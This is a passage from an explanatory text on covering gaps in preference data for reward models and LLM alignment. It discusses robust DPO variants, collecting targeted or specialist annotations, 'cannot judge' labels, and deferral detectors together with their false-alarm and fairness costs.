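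In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences that mostly favored text expressing fear, then tested them on preferences that increasingly favored anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test matched the training but deteriorated as the preferences changed, while the robust versions stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 prompts. With one setting of KLDPO, the model scored 0.75 on following instructions, compared with 0.62 for ordinary DPO, and 0.22 on math, compared with 0.03. Its score on multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36. The math score of 0.03 is so low that ordinary DPO may have damaged the model, in which case KLDPO's advantage comes partly from doing less damage.

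The results seem to conflict with those for Selective DPO, which improved small models by dropping the pairs that KLDPO emphasizes. The source of the labels may explain the difference. An automatic reward model labeled the pairs in the Llama experiment, so few labels would have contradicted the general pattern. In data from many sources, a high loss may indicate a neglected kind of prompt, a minority view or a mistake, and KLDPO gives all three more weight.

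Robustness also requires more data. In the bounds that Xu and colleagues prove, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples for ordinary DPO, but only with the fourth root for the robust versions. Halving the error would therefore take 4 times as much data for ordinary DPO and 16 times as much for the robust versions, although a better proof might narrow the difference.

Like other weighting methods, KLDPO can't help with a kind of prompt that its data lacks. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) illustrates an extreme case, in which the people who use a model are in a completely separate region from those who supplied its training data. The other version Xu and colleagues tested penalizes a model whose loss changes sharply when an input changes slightly. It might help with unusual spellings of familiar questions, but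 it would hardly help with a subject nobody annotated.

### Collecting the missing judgments

Collecting new judgments adds information that reweighting the existing ones cannot. In the worked example, about 2,200 more ambiguous comparisons would make the proportions of clear and ambiguous prompts match those in real use. The reward model would then learn from roughly 2,700 different ambiguous comparisons instead of 500 that each count several times. At the prices Lambert gives, the new comparisons would cost from about $2,200 to more than $22,000.

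For the offensive prompts, the developer could have people who agreed to such work judge a random sample of what annotators skipped. Suppose the developer draws 300 prompts and the reward model is right on 70% of them. Overall accuracy is then 75% + 7% = 82%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Without these judgments, the developer would know only that accuracy was between 75% and 85%. Because the developer chose the prompts at random, it knows each one's chance of selection and doesn't need a classifier to estimate the weights. Ling and colleagues similarly regard random sampling, or sampling within groups of similar patients, as the ideal way to design a trial whose results will apply more widely.

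A sample of this size can easily miss rare problems, and 300 comparisons are enough to measure a gap but probably too few to close it through training. The method also exposes people to the text the exclusion was meant to spare them.

Targeted annotation focuses on the comparisons that a reward model is most likely to get wrong. In the human-guided stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the developers tested their current reward model on comparisons that people had verified. For each one, they retrieved similar pairs from a large unverified pool. They retrieved up to eight if the model had chosen wrongly. If it had chosen correctly, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, such as four pairs when it gave the correct response a 60% chance of winning and one at 90%. AI models then labeled the new pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide. Over eight rounds, this stage accumulated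 about a million pairs.

This spends the budget where the model is weak, but it finds only weaknesses that appear in the verified comparisons. If those comparisons include no medical questions, the model can't get one wrong, so the search never retrieves any. A small random sample of exclusions could supply the missing starting points. The retrieved pairs are also unusually difficult, so the developer still needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

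For the question about the missed pill, the developer needs pharmacists. Specialists cost more and are harder to find, so a developer may rely on only a few. If five pharmacists supply all the medical comparisons, the reward model will learn their habits along with their knowledge. Specialists may also prefer a thorough answer that a worried person would struggle to follow. The developer could ask specialists which answers are safe, then ask ordinary users which of those is most helpful.

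A cheaper option is to let annotators record "cannot judge" and the reason, instead of skipping a prompt without explanation. Different reasons need different follow-up. If an annotator can't read Tamil, the prompt should go to someone who can, but if an annotator can't tell what "Should I tell her?" refers to, that is evidence that an assistant should ask. Counting these labels also shows how much of the data is missing, which determines how wide the range for overall accuracy must be. But the label doesn't show which response is better, so it can't replace a comparison. Annotators paid by the task may also use it to avoid slow work, and a developer that discourages this too strongly will get guesses instead.

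### Deferring on unfamiliar inputs

Until the developer has the missing judgments, the assistant can ask a question, give a more cautious answer or refer the person to someone qualified when a message looks unfamiliar. A detector identifies these messages by comparing each one with the annotated data, perhaps using the classifier that estimated the weights. This approach needs no preference labels for the missing kinds of prompt. It is similar to a doctor choosing not to prescribe a drug to a patient whom the trial excluded.

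False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the offensive prompts in the worked example and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then flag 12.5% of all messages, and 36% of those flags would be false alarms. If offensive prompts made up only 1% of messages, the share of false alarms would rise to 86%. Users would soon tire of an assistant that kept asking needless questions, and referring that many messages to human experts would be expensive.

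The detector also shares a weakness with similarity scores, since how familiar a message is doesn't reliably show how difficult it is. No single kind of deferral suits every prompt. Asking what the person means helps with "Should I tell her?", but it would only delay the answer to the tenant's complaint, which is already clear.

Deferral can also lead to worse service for people whose messages were left out of the data. If annotators rarely saw African American English, the detector may flag its speakers' messages more often, and they would face more questions and referrals than others who make the same request. Before using a detector, a developer should compare how often it flags equivalent requests from different groups. Where the rates differ, annotating more messages from the group flagged more often would address the cause.
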